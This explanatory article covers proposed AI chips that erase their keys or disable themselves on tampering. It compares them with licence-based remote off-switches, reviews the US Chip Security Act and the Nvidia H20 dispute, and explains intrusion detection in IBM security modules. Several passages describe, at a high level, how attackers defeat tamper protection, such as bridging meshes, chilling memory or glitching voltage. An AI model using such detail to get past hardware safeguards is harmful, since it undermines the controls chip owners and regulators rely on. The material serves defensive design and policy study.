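# AI chips that disable themselves when tampered with, without a remote command

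## What is a self-disabling chip, and how does it differ from a kill switch?

A self-disabling AI chip is a proposed processor that would erase its own secret keys, or permanently stop working, if it detected that someone had broken into its casing or altered its low-level code. The proposals come mostly from people who want to build rules about AI into hardware and worry that a chip's owner could open it and remove the rules. Unlike a chip with the better-known "kill switch", a self-disabling chip could not be ordered to stop by anyone outside it.

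An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells to data centres. Suppose one is sealed in an enclosure with a fine conducting mesh in its walls, and a small battery-powered circuit inside keeps measuring the mesh's electrical resistance. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes enclosures of this type. If someone cuts into the casing, the mesh breaks, its resistance changes, and the circuit wipes the chip's cryptographic keys, perhaps within milliseconds. The circuit does this without an internet connection or a command from outside.

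A cryptographic key is a long secret number. A chip that holds one can decrypt data that nobody else can read, and it can sign messages. A digital signature is a code attached to a message that only the holder of the secret key can make, but that anyone can check against a matching public key. Manufacturers usually sign their chips' firmware, the low-level code that runs a chip's own control processors, and a start-up check called secure boot lets only signed firmware run. Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the code it is running, which lets a remote customer tell a genuine, unaltered chip from an impostor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's H100 already has keys fused into the chip at the factory, secure boot and attestation.

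Zeroization is the deliberate erasure of keys and other secrets. For decades, hardware security modules (protected devices that store keys and use them without revealing them) have erased their secrets when they detect an intrusion. A zeroized chip can no longer sign attestations, and nobody can decrypt its stored data without the lost keys, but it may still be able to do arithmetic.

People use "kill switch" loosely for several mechanisms that disable a chip. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* uses the term for built-in controls that can disable GPUs remotely "without user knowledge and consent", and the company denies that its GPUs have any. Ansari's taxonomy of twenty hardware mechanisms uses "hardware-embedded off-switches" for both a chip that halts when an authority stops renewing its permission and a chip that blows its own fuses when someone breaks into it. The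 difference would matter a great deal to a government buying chips from abroad, so it helps to sort the mechanisms by what makes the chip stop.

### Four ways a chip can come to stop

The simplest trigger for a shutdown is an outside command. A manufacturer or government decides to shut the chip down and sends it a signed message. The chip checks the signature, then stops. A second message can reverse the shutdown, unless the first made the chip damage itself. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a full-chip kill switch the bluntest control available while a chip is running, since it would also disrupt any other work sharing the system.

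In practice, a chip's owner can also block the command, because they control the cables that lead into the chip. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places, behind physical shielding, with no internet connection.

Operating licences get round this by making the chip stop unless it receives a signed permission that expires and must be renewed. Petrie's design shows how this could work in hardware. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, are scattered across the chip, and each controls some simple but essential piece of logic, such as a switch that routes data. Each block has a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, and the owner passes this to an authoriser, who signs a licence valid only for that number. The block checks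 the signature against a public key wired into its circuitry and, if it is valid, raises the allowance. Each operation then lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block halts the logic it controls. Because every request uses a new random number, the owner cannot reuse an old licence. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such blocks would take up only about 0.5% of the area of an H100.

Here the authoriser decides whether a chip stops. If it declines to sign a new licence, the chip stops when its remaining allowance runs out, and a new licence restarts it. Some versions only slow the chip. Ansari describes a scheme from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which a GPU with an expired licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. But recovery depends on the authoriser still being able to issue licences. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips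 would never run again, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several countries or regions.

A chip can also stop because of a rule that it checks for itself. The best examples come from FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a proposal to pair AI chips with a supervising processor inside a sealed enclosure. One FlexHEG rule would cap the computation used to train a model. The supervising processor would count the operations and block any step that would exceed the cap. One government, a group of governments or the chip's owner could set the rule. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes "binding commitments", rules that an owner adopts voluntarily and then cannot revoke for a fixed time. The chip's own measurements would trigger the block, which damages nothing, so the chip could go back to work on tasks that the rule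 allows.

A location limit is a rule of the same family. The chip exchanges signals with a trusted computer, called a landmark, and the two measure the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a short delay proves that the landmark is close. A chip that could not prove it was somewhere permitted would drop into a restricted mode until it could. (The Chip Security Act, a US bill still under negotiation in November 2026, lists location checks among its options for detecting smuggled chips, according to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.)

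A tamper trigger responds to a physical attack, such as someone cutting into the chip in a workshop. The designers decide in advance what the sensors measure and which readings count as an attack, and the attacker's actions then set off the response. A flat battery may also set it off. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which loss of battery power triggers the response, so an attacker can't wait for the sensors to die. Once the response erases the chip's keys, nobody can read them back out, and if it also blows fuses throughout the circuitry, the chip is permanently unusable. Altered firmware is usually a milder case, because a chip that blocks unsigned code at start-up may well run again once somebody restores the signed version.

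### What "no command channel" means

A command channel is any path by which a message from outside can cause a chip to stop. In the strict sense, a way of disabling a chip has no command channel only if neither sending nor withholding a message can trigger it. Withheld messages count because an authoriser can stop a licensed chip by sending nothing, so testing whether the chip responds to a stop message is not enough.

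Licence expiry fails this test even though the counter and the circuit that compares it with zero are both on the chip. The chip halts without receiving any outside signal, but an official in another country may have picked the date. Petrie and colleagues call the expiring licence the only reliable form of remote off-switch, since the owner can block a stop message but cannot forge a missing licence. Calling a mechanism "local" therefore describes where it sits but not who can make it act. NVIDIA's wording also misses this outside control, at least on a literal reading, because the owner of a licensed chip would normally know about the licence and would have accepted it at purchase.

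A location limit can act as a kill switch if the chip's signals identify it, because whoever runs the landmarks used to check its location can shut the chip down by not answering. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the signals anonymous, so that the operator cannot single out a chip, or letting the chip accept landmarks belonging to several states. They concede that an operator could get around anonymity by ignoring all anonymous signals.

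A cap on computation looks better, because a chip can count its own operations without outside help, but somebody will want to change the cap. The FlexHEG designers want rules that governments can revise as AI develops, and one of their options is for the chip to stop unless the owner installs new firmware every three months or so. An authority that signs the updates could then tighten the cap until the chip was useless for serious work, or issue no updates and let the deadline pass. Petrie and colleagues recognized this danger in their 2024 report and proposed two restraints. The chip could accept only updates signed by a set number of the parties to an agreement, and it could keep a permanent right to fall back on a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips could work together. These restraints would make abuse harder, but a large enough group of signatories could still use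 the updates to disable chips.

A tamper trigger passes the test as long as nothing connects it to the parts of the chip that receive messages. The test covers only messages, so someone with physical access can still destroy a chip that passes, either by drilling into it or, if the design treats power loss as an attack, by keeping it unplugged for long enough.

### FlexHEG and its tamper circuit

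FlexHEG would combine a tamper trigger with rules the chip checks itself, so it is a useful example for showing how the two differ. The idea began with David "davidad" Dalrymple, a researcher at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, set a strict standard: there should be no technically viable way to bypass the chip's checks without leaving the device permanently inoperable. A three-part report commissioned by ARIA followed in April 2025.

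In the 2025 design, a secure enclosure forms a physical barrier around the AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor is auditable and sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect all data and instructions going in or out. It can encrypt what leaves, check how the owner uses the AI chip, and sign claims such as "this model took fewer than so many operations to train" without revealing anything more about the model. It can also enforce rules if the owner configures it to or a government requires it. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor's design to be open source so that states that distrust each other could each inspect it.

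Tamper protection surrounds all of this. Petrie and Aarne distinguish tamper-evident enclosures, which leave traces of an intrusion for an inspector to find later, from tamper-responsive ones, which detect the intrusion and act at once. Trying to open a tamper-responsive enclosure wipes the secrets on both processors, including the key that signs the claims. In the 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues, the intrusion always destroyed the AI chip as well, but by 2025 they had made that step optional.

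A FlexHEG device could therefore stop in two separate ways. The guarantee processor could block the AI chip without harming it, for example because a licence had lapsed, and the tamper response could erase the chip's keys or ruin it. In a footnote in the first part of the 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues write that the parts that detect and respond to tampering would form a self-contained unit, separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

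The guarantee processor takes in firmware updates, licences and messages from other chips. If it also had a wire to the fuses, anyone able to sign its firmware, or to find a bad enough bug in it, might be able to destroy every chip of that design in a day. A tamper circuit with no wire from the processor cannot receive an order to blow them. The footnote describes planned hardware, though, so a buyer would have to verify that the finished chip matched it. A year later, Ansari still rated embedded off-switches, including those that blow fuses, as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

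The footnote also covers only the tamper circuit. A device could have an isolated tamper circuit and also a guarantee processor that shuts everything down when a licence runs out. For a buyer who fears being switched off from abroad, the whole device has to pass the test. Petrie and colleagues recommend the configuration that comes closest, though for a different purpose, which is to keep a chip from forcing its owner to report to anyone. In this configuration, the guarantee processor only verifies claims, perhaps with some binding commitments that the owner has chosen, and nobody can force an update. If a manufacturer could build a data-centre chip like that, which disabled itself only in response to intrusion, it would still be unclear whether the chip could withstand its most likely attackers and whether its owner would be safe from the coercion that makes governments fear a remote shutdown.

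## Why do states and buyers object to remote shutdown?

A country that fills its data centres with imported AI chips may later have a dispute with the country that made them. If the maker or its government can shut the chips down remotely, the buyer negotiates under that threat even if nobody mentions it. This worry takes several forms, and how serious each one is depends partly on how the shutdown would work.

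### How an authoriser could stop a chip

Because an owner can block a stop command by disconnecting the chips, the more serious proposals rely on operating licences. In Petrie's first licensing design, from 2024, the manufacturer would add a check to the chip's signed firmware, which would not run the chip without a current licence from a regulator. The chip would not need an internet connection, because the owner could download the licence on another machine and transfer it. Secure boot would prevent the owner from installing firmware without the check. The chip would also have to reject old firmware, or the owner could reinstall an earlier signed version without the check.

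In the September 2025 paper on embedded off-switches, Petrie describes the firmware version as the fastest way to deploy a hardware-backed off-switch, because it relies on security features that chips already have. Its weakness is its single point of failure. A sophisticated attacker who got past the one check, perhaps with a precisely timed disturbance in the supply voltage, would have full use of the chip.

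The 2025 design replaced that check with thousands of security blocks, each with its own usage allowance. Petrie wanted it to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips and, more ambitiously, to resist a government that had the chips in its own laboratories. Attackers of computer systems normally need only one success, but Petrie argues that here they would have to defeat thousands of blocks without damaging the useful circuitry beside them. They could try using a focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires circuits with a stream of charged atoms. But the features on the newest chips are too small for most such tools to resolve, and each chip would need thousands of precise edits.

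Reading secrets out of the main type of block would not help either, because it contains only a public key. The remaining danger is that someone breaks the signature scheme itself, for example with a quantum computer, so Petrie sketches a backup block that uses no cryptography. It holds 10,000 secret bits, and the authoriser keeps a copy. Each month the block picks 50 positions at random, and a valid licence must contain the bits at those positions. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. An owner who had recorded them all would then know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the other 25, which have 2²⁵ (roughly 34 million) possible combinations. If the block makes each attempt take a second, trying them all takes about a year, and a correct guess keeps that one block unlocked for only another month.

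The better these defences work, the more completely the authoriser controls the chip. One of Petrie's stated goals is to prevent anyone from exploiting the blocks to stop legitimate use, but the authoriser decides which uses are legitimate. Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be, mentioning domestic regulators or a group of countries bound by an agreement. A foreign buyer would probably care more about who the authoriser is than about any detail of the circuitry.

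The buyer would also want to know how fast a refusal takes effect. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't stop honest users. An owner whose authoriser stopped signing would have the same few days' grace. But a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a data centre that had a blackout during the dispute would lose its remaining days at once.

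### What buyers are afraid of

The simplest fear is blackmail. An exporting government could threaten to stop renewing a customer country's licences unless that country changes its trade policy or its vote at the United Nations, and it might never have to carry out the threat. Governments can already pressure each other with export bans, but a ban only withholds future chips, whereas a shutdown disables chips that the buyer has already paid for and built services on. The exporting government could also adjust the pressure by renewing licences for only some of the chips. If it used the threat, its other customers would hear about it and start looking for ways to stop depending on its chips. That might restrain a government that sells chips to many countries, but probably less so in a serious dispute.

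In a war or a crisis close to one, a government might skip the bargaining and try to stop every chip its opponent has. Data centres expect chips to fail a few at a time, and they keep spares. A refusal to sign would stop the whole fleet within days, including the spares, at the moment when replacements were hardest to get. Longer licences would soften the blow. A one-year licence would outlast many crises, provided the power stayed on, but it would also give an owner who had started breaking the rules up to a year before the chips stopped. (A stolen chip would stop anyway, because it would lose its allowance when the thief unplugged it.)

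No government is publicly known to have remotely shut down another country's AI chips, so both fears are based on reasoning about incentives. Even a buyer who trusts the exporting country's current government has to consider the next one, since the chips may run for five years or more.

Someone other than the authoriser might also get hold of the controls. If chips obey a signed stop command, whoever steals the signing key can stop all of them. If chips need licences to run, the thief can issue unlimited licences, which defeats the off-switch but doesn't harm legitimate owners. An outsider who wants to stop licensed chips would do better to destroy the signing keys or cut the route by which licences arrive. In case the route is cut, Petrie proposes emergency channels such as satellite links, or carrying the licences by hand on storage devices.

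Petrie's main protection against theft is to split the signing power among several independent parties. This can also protect against blackmail, but the two aims conflict, because each extra signature a licence requires makes theft harder and a shutdown easier. Suppose seven countries each hold a key, and a licence needs five signatures. A thief must steal five keys, but any three countries can stop every chip by refusing to sign, because the other four are too few. If a licence needed only two signatures, it would take six refusals to stop the chips, but a thief would need only two keys. In general, if a licence needs *k* signatures out of *n*, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to stop the chips. A buyer worried about coercion should ask how many refusals would stop its chips, and whether its own allies hold enough keys to keep them running.

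Finally, buyers who fear any of this can buy from someone else. The exporter then loses sales without having misused the switch, and perhaps without having built one, since a rumour may be enough. Lost sales also weaken the policy, because a licensing scheme cannot control a rival manufacturer's chips. How many buyers would leave depends on the alternatives. While American chips are well ahead, many customers may complain but still buy them. However, a government that already wants to build up its own chip industry has a good reason to publicly treat the danger as serious.

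### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

China's dispute with Nvidia in the summer of 2025 shows how easily suspicion of remote shutdown can arise. The dispute concerned the H20, a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's alleged risk of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and to hand over supporting documents. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for location tracking and remote shutdown were mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

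Nvidia responded on 5 August that its chips have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. It also argued against adding them, saying that such built-in controls would help hackers and hostile actors. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read protected communications. Researchers found security flaws in that chip. Nvidia also rejected comparisons between a GPU kill switch and the feature that lets people wipe a stolen phone, because the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature.

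The summons is weak evidence that Chinese officials believed the H20 had a kill switch, because they had other reasons to steer companies towards Chinese chips and a security scare would help with that. It is better evidence for the commercial objection. Congress had only begun to discuss tracking requirements when a foreign regulator used the discussion against chips that Nvidia had designed before it started. A denial could not settle the matter, since a company with a secret backdoor would also deny it, and it is hard to know how a buyer could check for a hidden trigger.

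American industry has also questioned whether chip tracking would work, an objection that has little to do with coercion. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That objection now looks weaker. In November Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

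Nvidia has since gone further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors for US government audits. This is consistent with the 2025 statement, because tracking a chip does not stop it, but it may not reassure officials in Beijing.

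### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is mainly an anti-smuggling bill, and its treatment of disablement has changed a good deal since 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House version of the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. It would have required exported AI chips to have location verification within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would have had to report credible information of tampering, including attempts to disable or fool a chip's security mechanisms, but the chip itself would not have had to respond. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Republican Tom Cotton, was nearly identical.

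Neither bill mentioned kill switches or ruled them out. Both would have given the Secretary of Commerce a year to study additional mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Secretary would then have had two more years to require any mechanism judged appropriate. Critics at the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, took this to mean slowing chips down or fitting them with a kill switch. That was a fair reading, since the purpose of modifying a smuggled chip would be to make it less useful. Lawmakers also saw some risk of new security holes, since both bills told the Secretary to examine whether each method would introduce vulnerabilities.

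Huizenga's discussion draft of 29 August, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), dropped the study of modifying functionality. It also added a clause under which the act could not be read as requiring the Secretary to impose mechanisms that might hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing means restricting a chip to permitted places.) The draft came four weeks after the Chinese summons, though that doesn't show that the summons prompted the change.

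The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026. The vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The passages that Rehman quotes from the committee's text are looser than the May 2025 bill. The main requirement changed from verifying a chip's location to verifying whether someone had illegally diverted it, and the deadline doubled to a year. The Secretary "may", rather than "shall", require further mechanisms after the later study.

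The committee also changed what happens when a security mechanism fails. Under the March text, companies would have to report to the Commerce Department when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still in legitimate hands, including when there was evidence of tampering. They would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A self-disabling chip, by contrast, could lose its keys because of a broken sensor before anyone had looked at it. The bill leaves the response to people, who can find out whether the chip was smuggled or the equipment was faulty.

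Supporters of the bill answer the fear of remote shutdown by pointing to its rule of construction. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, backed the bill the day before the committee vote and listed among its merits a rule ensuring that the required mechanisms "do not affect the functionality of advanced chips". On this view, the bill already forbids the kill switches that critics object to.

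The wording that Huizenga offered for the next defence bill gives buyers less than that. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, provides that nothing in the section may be construed "to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, and it again gives kill switches as the example. Congress would therefore not be ordering the Commerce Department to require kill switches, but it would not be forbidding the department to do so either, as a sentence beginning "The Secretary shall not require" would have done. The same list of rules preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export control law, and nothing in it stops a manufacturer from choosing to add a kill switch. A court might well take the clause as a sign that Congress did not want kill switches, but a foreign government is unlikely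 to rely on an American court's interpretation to protect its data centres.

The June clause also does not distinguish between remote and local triggers. It covers any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, which would seem to include a circuit that destroys the chip when someone cuts into it, even if no outsider could set it off. The amendment does direct the Secretary to study ways of preventing tampering, which could include sealed enclosures. But under another rule in the list, the act does not direct the Secretary to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The law probably won't bring tamper-responsive chips to market soon.

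The June text does address the danger of losing customers. The Secretary would have to compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year. The Secretary could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if ordinary export controls had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of rival foreign chips. Congress would receive at least 30 days' notice, with figures to justify the waiver.

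In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the act and two other measures aimed at China to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and was the last senator whose approval the negotiators needed, signalled his support on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

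As of 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the defence bill, but the bill had not become law. Faisal describes the agreed measure as location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips, and does not mention disabling them. Negotiators expected to release the full text within days. Until it is released, buyers will not know whether the kill-switch clause survived or how it is worded.

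## How do hardware security modules detect intrusion and erase their keys?

Customers can already buy a small computer that destroys its own secrets when someone breaks into it. The best-documented example is the IBM 4758, a hardware security module that went on sale in August 1997 as a plug-in card for servers. Its sealed package held a processor, encryption circuits and a small memory for keys. IBM has sold several successors, and its engineers have published much of the reasoning behind the design.

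### From lid switches to meshes

From the 1960s, many people could use one computer at the same time, and flaws in its operating system could expose one user's keys or bank PINs to another user's program. Manufacturers responded by moving these secrets into a separate box, the hardware security module. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001) describes the early modules as little more than microprocessors in strong metal cases. Opening the lid cut the power, which erased the secrets held in memory.

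An attacker could bypass the lid switch by drilling through the lid. Manufacturers therefore added photocells, to detect light entering through a hole, and tilt sensors. They also began setting the electronics in epoxy resin, hoping that someone would notice if an attacker dug into it. But an attacker with a few minutes alone with the module, perhaps dressed as a maintenance engineer, could scrape the resin away with a knife and attach a probe to the wires leading to the processor. For some encryption methods, watching a single data line during the calculation was enough to recover the key.

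A conductive mesh protects the whole surface, not just the lid. For an early prototype, IBM's engineers wound fine nichrome wire around the electronics before pouring in the resin, so that anyone digging through the resin would break the wire and trigger the circuit to erase the keys.

By the time of the 4758, the team had decided not to rely on visible damage. Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, feared that a skilled attacker could open a module, alter it and reassemble it well enough to fool a trained analyst. They also doubted that anyone would check for damage, because the customer who unpacks the card usually can't do a forensic examination and may be the attacker. The manufacturer could do one, but might not want to be liable for missing something.

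They therefore combined sensors with materials that are hard to get through. The materials were meant to make it very difficult to get in without disturbing a sensor, not to keep an attacker out indefinitely.

### One intrusion, step by step

If a thief pulls a 4758 out of a server, the card loses outside power, but a small battery continues to power its key memory and tamper circuit.

A thief who cuts through the card's metal shield reaches a layer of hard resin. The resin contains a flexible sheet that is wrapped around the electronics and carries four overlapping zigzag conductors. The card's thin, flat cable exits between two folds of the sheet, so the sheet needs no gap for a connector.

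To avoid changing anything the circuit measures, a thief can attach a wire to a conductor on both sides of the planned cut so that current keeps flowing. The thief has to find the conductor first. IBM made the conductors from a non-metallic material that closely resembles the surrounding resin, so they are hard to see, and whatever removes the resin is likely to damage them too. The circuit also monitors the layers for contact with each other, so a metal tool that touches two layers at once can set off the alarm without cutting anything.

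Say the drill slips and cuts one conductor. The break changes the conductor's resistance, and the tamper circuit registers the change. (Some enclosures measure capacitance instead, which is how much electric charge a conductor stores at a given voltage. It shifts when part of the track is missing. Petrie and Aarne also describe an enclosure that measures how radio waves behave inside it, though its developers had tested detection only with metal probes.)

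The circuit then switches the key memory's power connection to ground. This memory is static RAM, which holds data only while it has power, and grounding the connection drains it quickly. At the same time, the circuit isolates the memory's data and control lines, because current leaking in through them could preserve the contents. The card's main processor is not involved. Smith and Weingart preferred this method to having the processor overwrite the keys, because the processor might stop working before it finished.

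Finally, the circuit holds the rest of the card in reset, which keeps the processor from running. The thief now has an intact processor and a lot of stored data, but no keys.

IBM's later modules follow the same pattern. In its security policy for the 4770, IBM (2023) states that the module clears its key memory in less than a millisecond. The module has very little to clear because the private key it uses to prove its identity is stored encrypted in ordinary flash memory, and only the key that decrypts it is in the fast-erasing memory. IBM uses an AES key to protect stored keys here, and AES keys are at most 32 bytes long. Once the module has erased those bytes, an attacker can copy the whole flash memory and learn nothing useful from it.

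IBM wrote the 4770's start-up code so that it cannot finish without the module's secrets. Erasing them therefore disables the module permanently. An AI chip, however, might still calculate normally without its keys.

The 4770 also shows that a manufacturer can separate a tamper circuit from the parts that receive messages, as the FlexHEG designers propose. Only the module's hardware can trigger the tamper erasure, and the application firmware is not involved. Administrators can clear the keys that applications use with a separate, signed command, but IBM lists the start-up secrets as erased only by tampering. If the module works as IBM describes, that command cannot permanently disable it.

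### The race against the intruder

Erasing a key protects it only if the erasure finishes before the intruder gets there. As an inequality:

detection time + erasure time < time the intruder needs to reach the secret

All three times belong to the same intrusion, and the clock starts when the intruder first disturbs a sensor.

Petrie and Aarne put the response time of active sensing, in which a powered circuit constantly monitors the mesh, at around a millisecond. IBM's erasure adds less than a millisecond, so 2 milliseconds is a reasonable total. If a drill breaks through the mesh 10 millimetres from the key memory and advances 5 millimetres a second, it reaches the memory in 2 seconds, which is 1,000 times as long as the module needs to detect the intrusion and erase the keys.

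Instead of running a sensor constantly, some devices measure their casing and derive a key from it, using a physically unclonable function (PUF). Petrie and Aarne estimate that this may take seconds, which could be too slow to stop a drill. If the check takes 3 seconds, the device detects the hole a second after the drill reaches its target. The same check would finish in plenty of time against someone scraping at resin with a knife for three minutes. The designer therefore has to plan for the fastest tool an attacker could plausibly use.

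Even with a thousandfold margin, an attacker can defeat a mesh and a fast circuit without drilling faster. If the attacker successfully bridges the mesh, the circuit detects nothing and never starts erasing the keys. An attacker can also make the memory keep its contents after the circuit has cut the power.

### Why cold and radiation count as attacks

Static RAM normally loses its data soon after it loses power, but cold slows this down. Below about −20 °C, according to the Cambridge page, the memory can hold its contents for many minutes. Smith and Weingart warn that at low temperatures this can happen even with the power connection shorted to ground. If the data takes ten minutes to fade and an intruder needs three minutes to reach the chip, the intruder can get the key even if the mesh detects the intrusion and the circuit responds within milliseconds.

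The 4758 therefore has a temperature sensor that triggers erasure before the memory gets too cold to erase. It also has a radiation sensor, because X-rays and other ionising radiation can make static RAM retain its data too.

If a memory cell holds the same value for long enough, the value also leaves a physical trace that may survive erasure. A fast tamper response cannot remove this trace. IBM's software prevents it from forming by periodically changing every stored 1 to a 0 and every 0 to a 1, so that no cell holds one value for too long.

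An attacker can sometimes make a processor skip a step, such as checking a signature, by briefly raising or lowering its supply voltage or by adding an extra pulse to the clock signal that paces it. The 4758 generates its own clock signals internally to block extra pulses. It stops the processor when the voltage is too low and treats an excessive voltage as tampering. Petrie and Aarne say sensors should also detect lasers and sudden temperature changes. Radio emissions and changes in power use can reveal what a processor is calculating, so the 4758 also has a metal shield and a filter on its power supply.

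Some of these conditions also arise innocently, for example when a server room overheats. IBM therefore gives the 4770 two levels of response. In mild cases the module pauses until conditions return to normal, and it keeps its keys. In severe cases it erases them. IBM's nominal thresholds are as follows:

| Condition | Module pauses, keeps keys | Module erases keys |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | below 0 °C | below −38 °C |
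| Heat | above 83 °C | above 90 °C |
| Low voltage on the 5-volt supply | below 4.76 V | no threshold |
| High voltage on the 5-volt supply | above 5.89 V | above 6.28 V |
| Low battery voltage | no threshold | below 2.4 V |
| Penetration of the mesh | never | always |

Memory can retain data at −20 °C, but the 4770 doesn't erase its keys until the temperature falls to −38 °C. This seems to let an attacker cool the module enough to preserve the keys without triggering erasure. IBM doesn't explain the threshold. One likely reason is that the 4770 clears its key memory instead of just cutting the power, so it depends less on the data fading. How long data lasts in the cold also varies between memory chips. And a module that erased its keys at −20 °C might be disabled by cold weather during delivery.

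The two low-voltage rows show why the battery matters. Losing the 5-volt supply only pauses the module, because owners need to switch servers off and move cards between them. The tamper circuit must then keep running on the battery. Otherwise a thief could unplug the card, cut the mesh, rearrange the wiring, repair the damage and plug the card back in. The 4758's circuit switches to the battery when the power goes off and back when it returns, without interrupting its monitoring of the mesh.

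The 4770 also erases its keys if a thief drains the battery. It does this while the battery still has 2.4 volts, presumably because a circuit with no power cannot erase anything and chilled memory might still hold the keys after the battery dies.

### The cost of false alarms

A tamper circuit has to respond to an apparent attack without confirming that it is real, because erasing the keys after an attack succeeds would be too late. So it will sometimes destroy the keys of a module that nobody has attacked. Smith and Weingart give cold storage and clumsy battery changes as examples of causes, and say such accidents are arguably inevitable in many designs of this kind.

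IBM made the problem harder by installing the keys at the factory, because the shipper has to keep a card with keys inside its safe temperature range all the way to the customer. But installing the keys there protects the card during delivery. If IBM had shipped empty cards and let customers load the keys, someone could have altered a card on the way, before it held any secrets.

After a false alarm, the owner has a card that is physically sound but has no keys, and will want the manufacturer to load new ones. But an attacker could open a card, replace some of its parts, close it again and send it in, also claiming a false alarm. The manufacturer would normally tell a genuine card from an altered one by its secret keys, which the tamper response has erased. Smith and Weingart call the problem "basically unsolvable".

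As a compromise, one component of the 4758 holds additional secrets that a tamper response does not erase, and a trusted authority can use them to identify the card and revive it. A well-funded attacker could take a card apart, extract these secrets and build a convincing fake. Revival therefore wipes any secrets left in the card and leaves it unable to prove that it is genuine until the manufacturer certifies it again. The new certificate can warn that the card was revived, so customers can decide whether to trust it.

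IBM describes the loss as permanent for the 4770. According to Thales' *Tamper Events*, opening the chassis of a Thales module halts it and locks its stored keys, but decommissions the module only if the owner has chosen that setting. An owner who mainly fears thieves can reasonably turn the setting on, but it would be useless for enforcing rules against the owner, who would leave it off.

### What levels 3 and 4 require

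Customers can't test a module's defences without destroying it, so they rely on certification. The main standard is FIPS 140, which the US government applies to products that protect sensitive information. Independent laboratories test each module, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly issue the certificates. The current version, FIPS 140-3, takes its technical requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. Only the top two of its four levels require a module to erase its keys in response to a physical intrusion.

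Level 3 mainly protects the module's openings, and doesn't require the module to detect a drill coming through a solid wall. The module needs a strong enclosure or a hard coating, and opening any door or removable cover must immediately erase all unencrypted keys. Ventilation holes must not give a probe a straight path inside. The manufacturer also has to deal with extreme temperatures and voltages, but may do so by passing tests instead of fitting sensors.

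At level 4, the FIPS 140-3 standard requires a detection envelope, such as a mesh, around the module so that penetration from any direction triggers erasure. Level 4 also makes temperature and voltage sensors compulsory, and the module must resist attempts to induce faults in its circuits. The standard requires immediate erasure but doesn't set a limit in milliseconds. *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, published by the security module maker Utimaco, describes level 4 as the only level designed for places where physical security cannot be guaranteed. Such places include a data centre whose owner wants to defeat the chip's rules.

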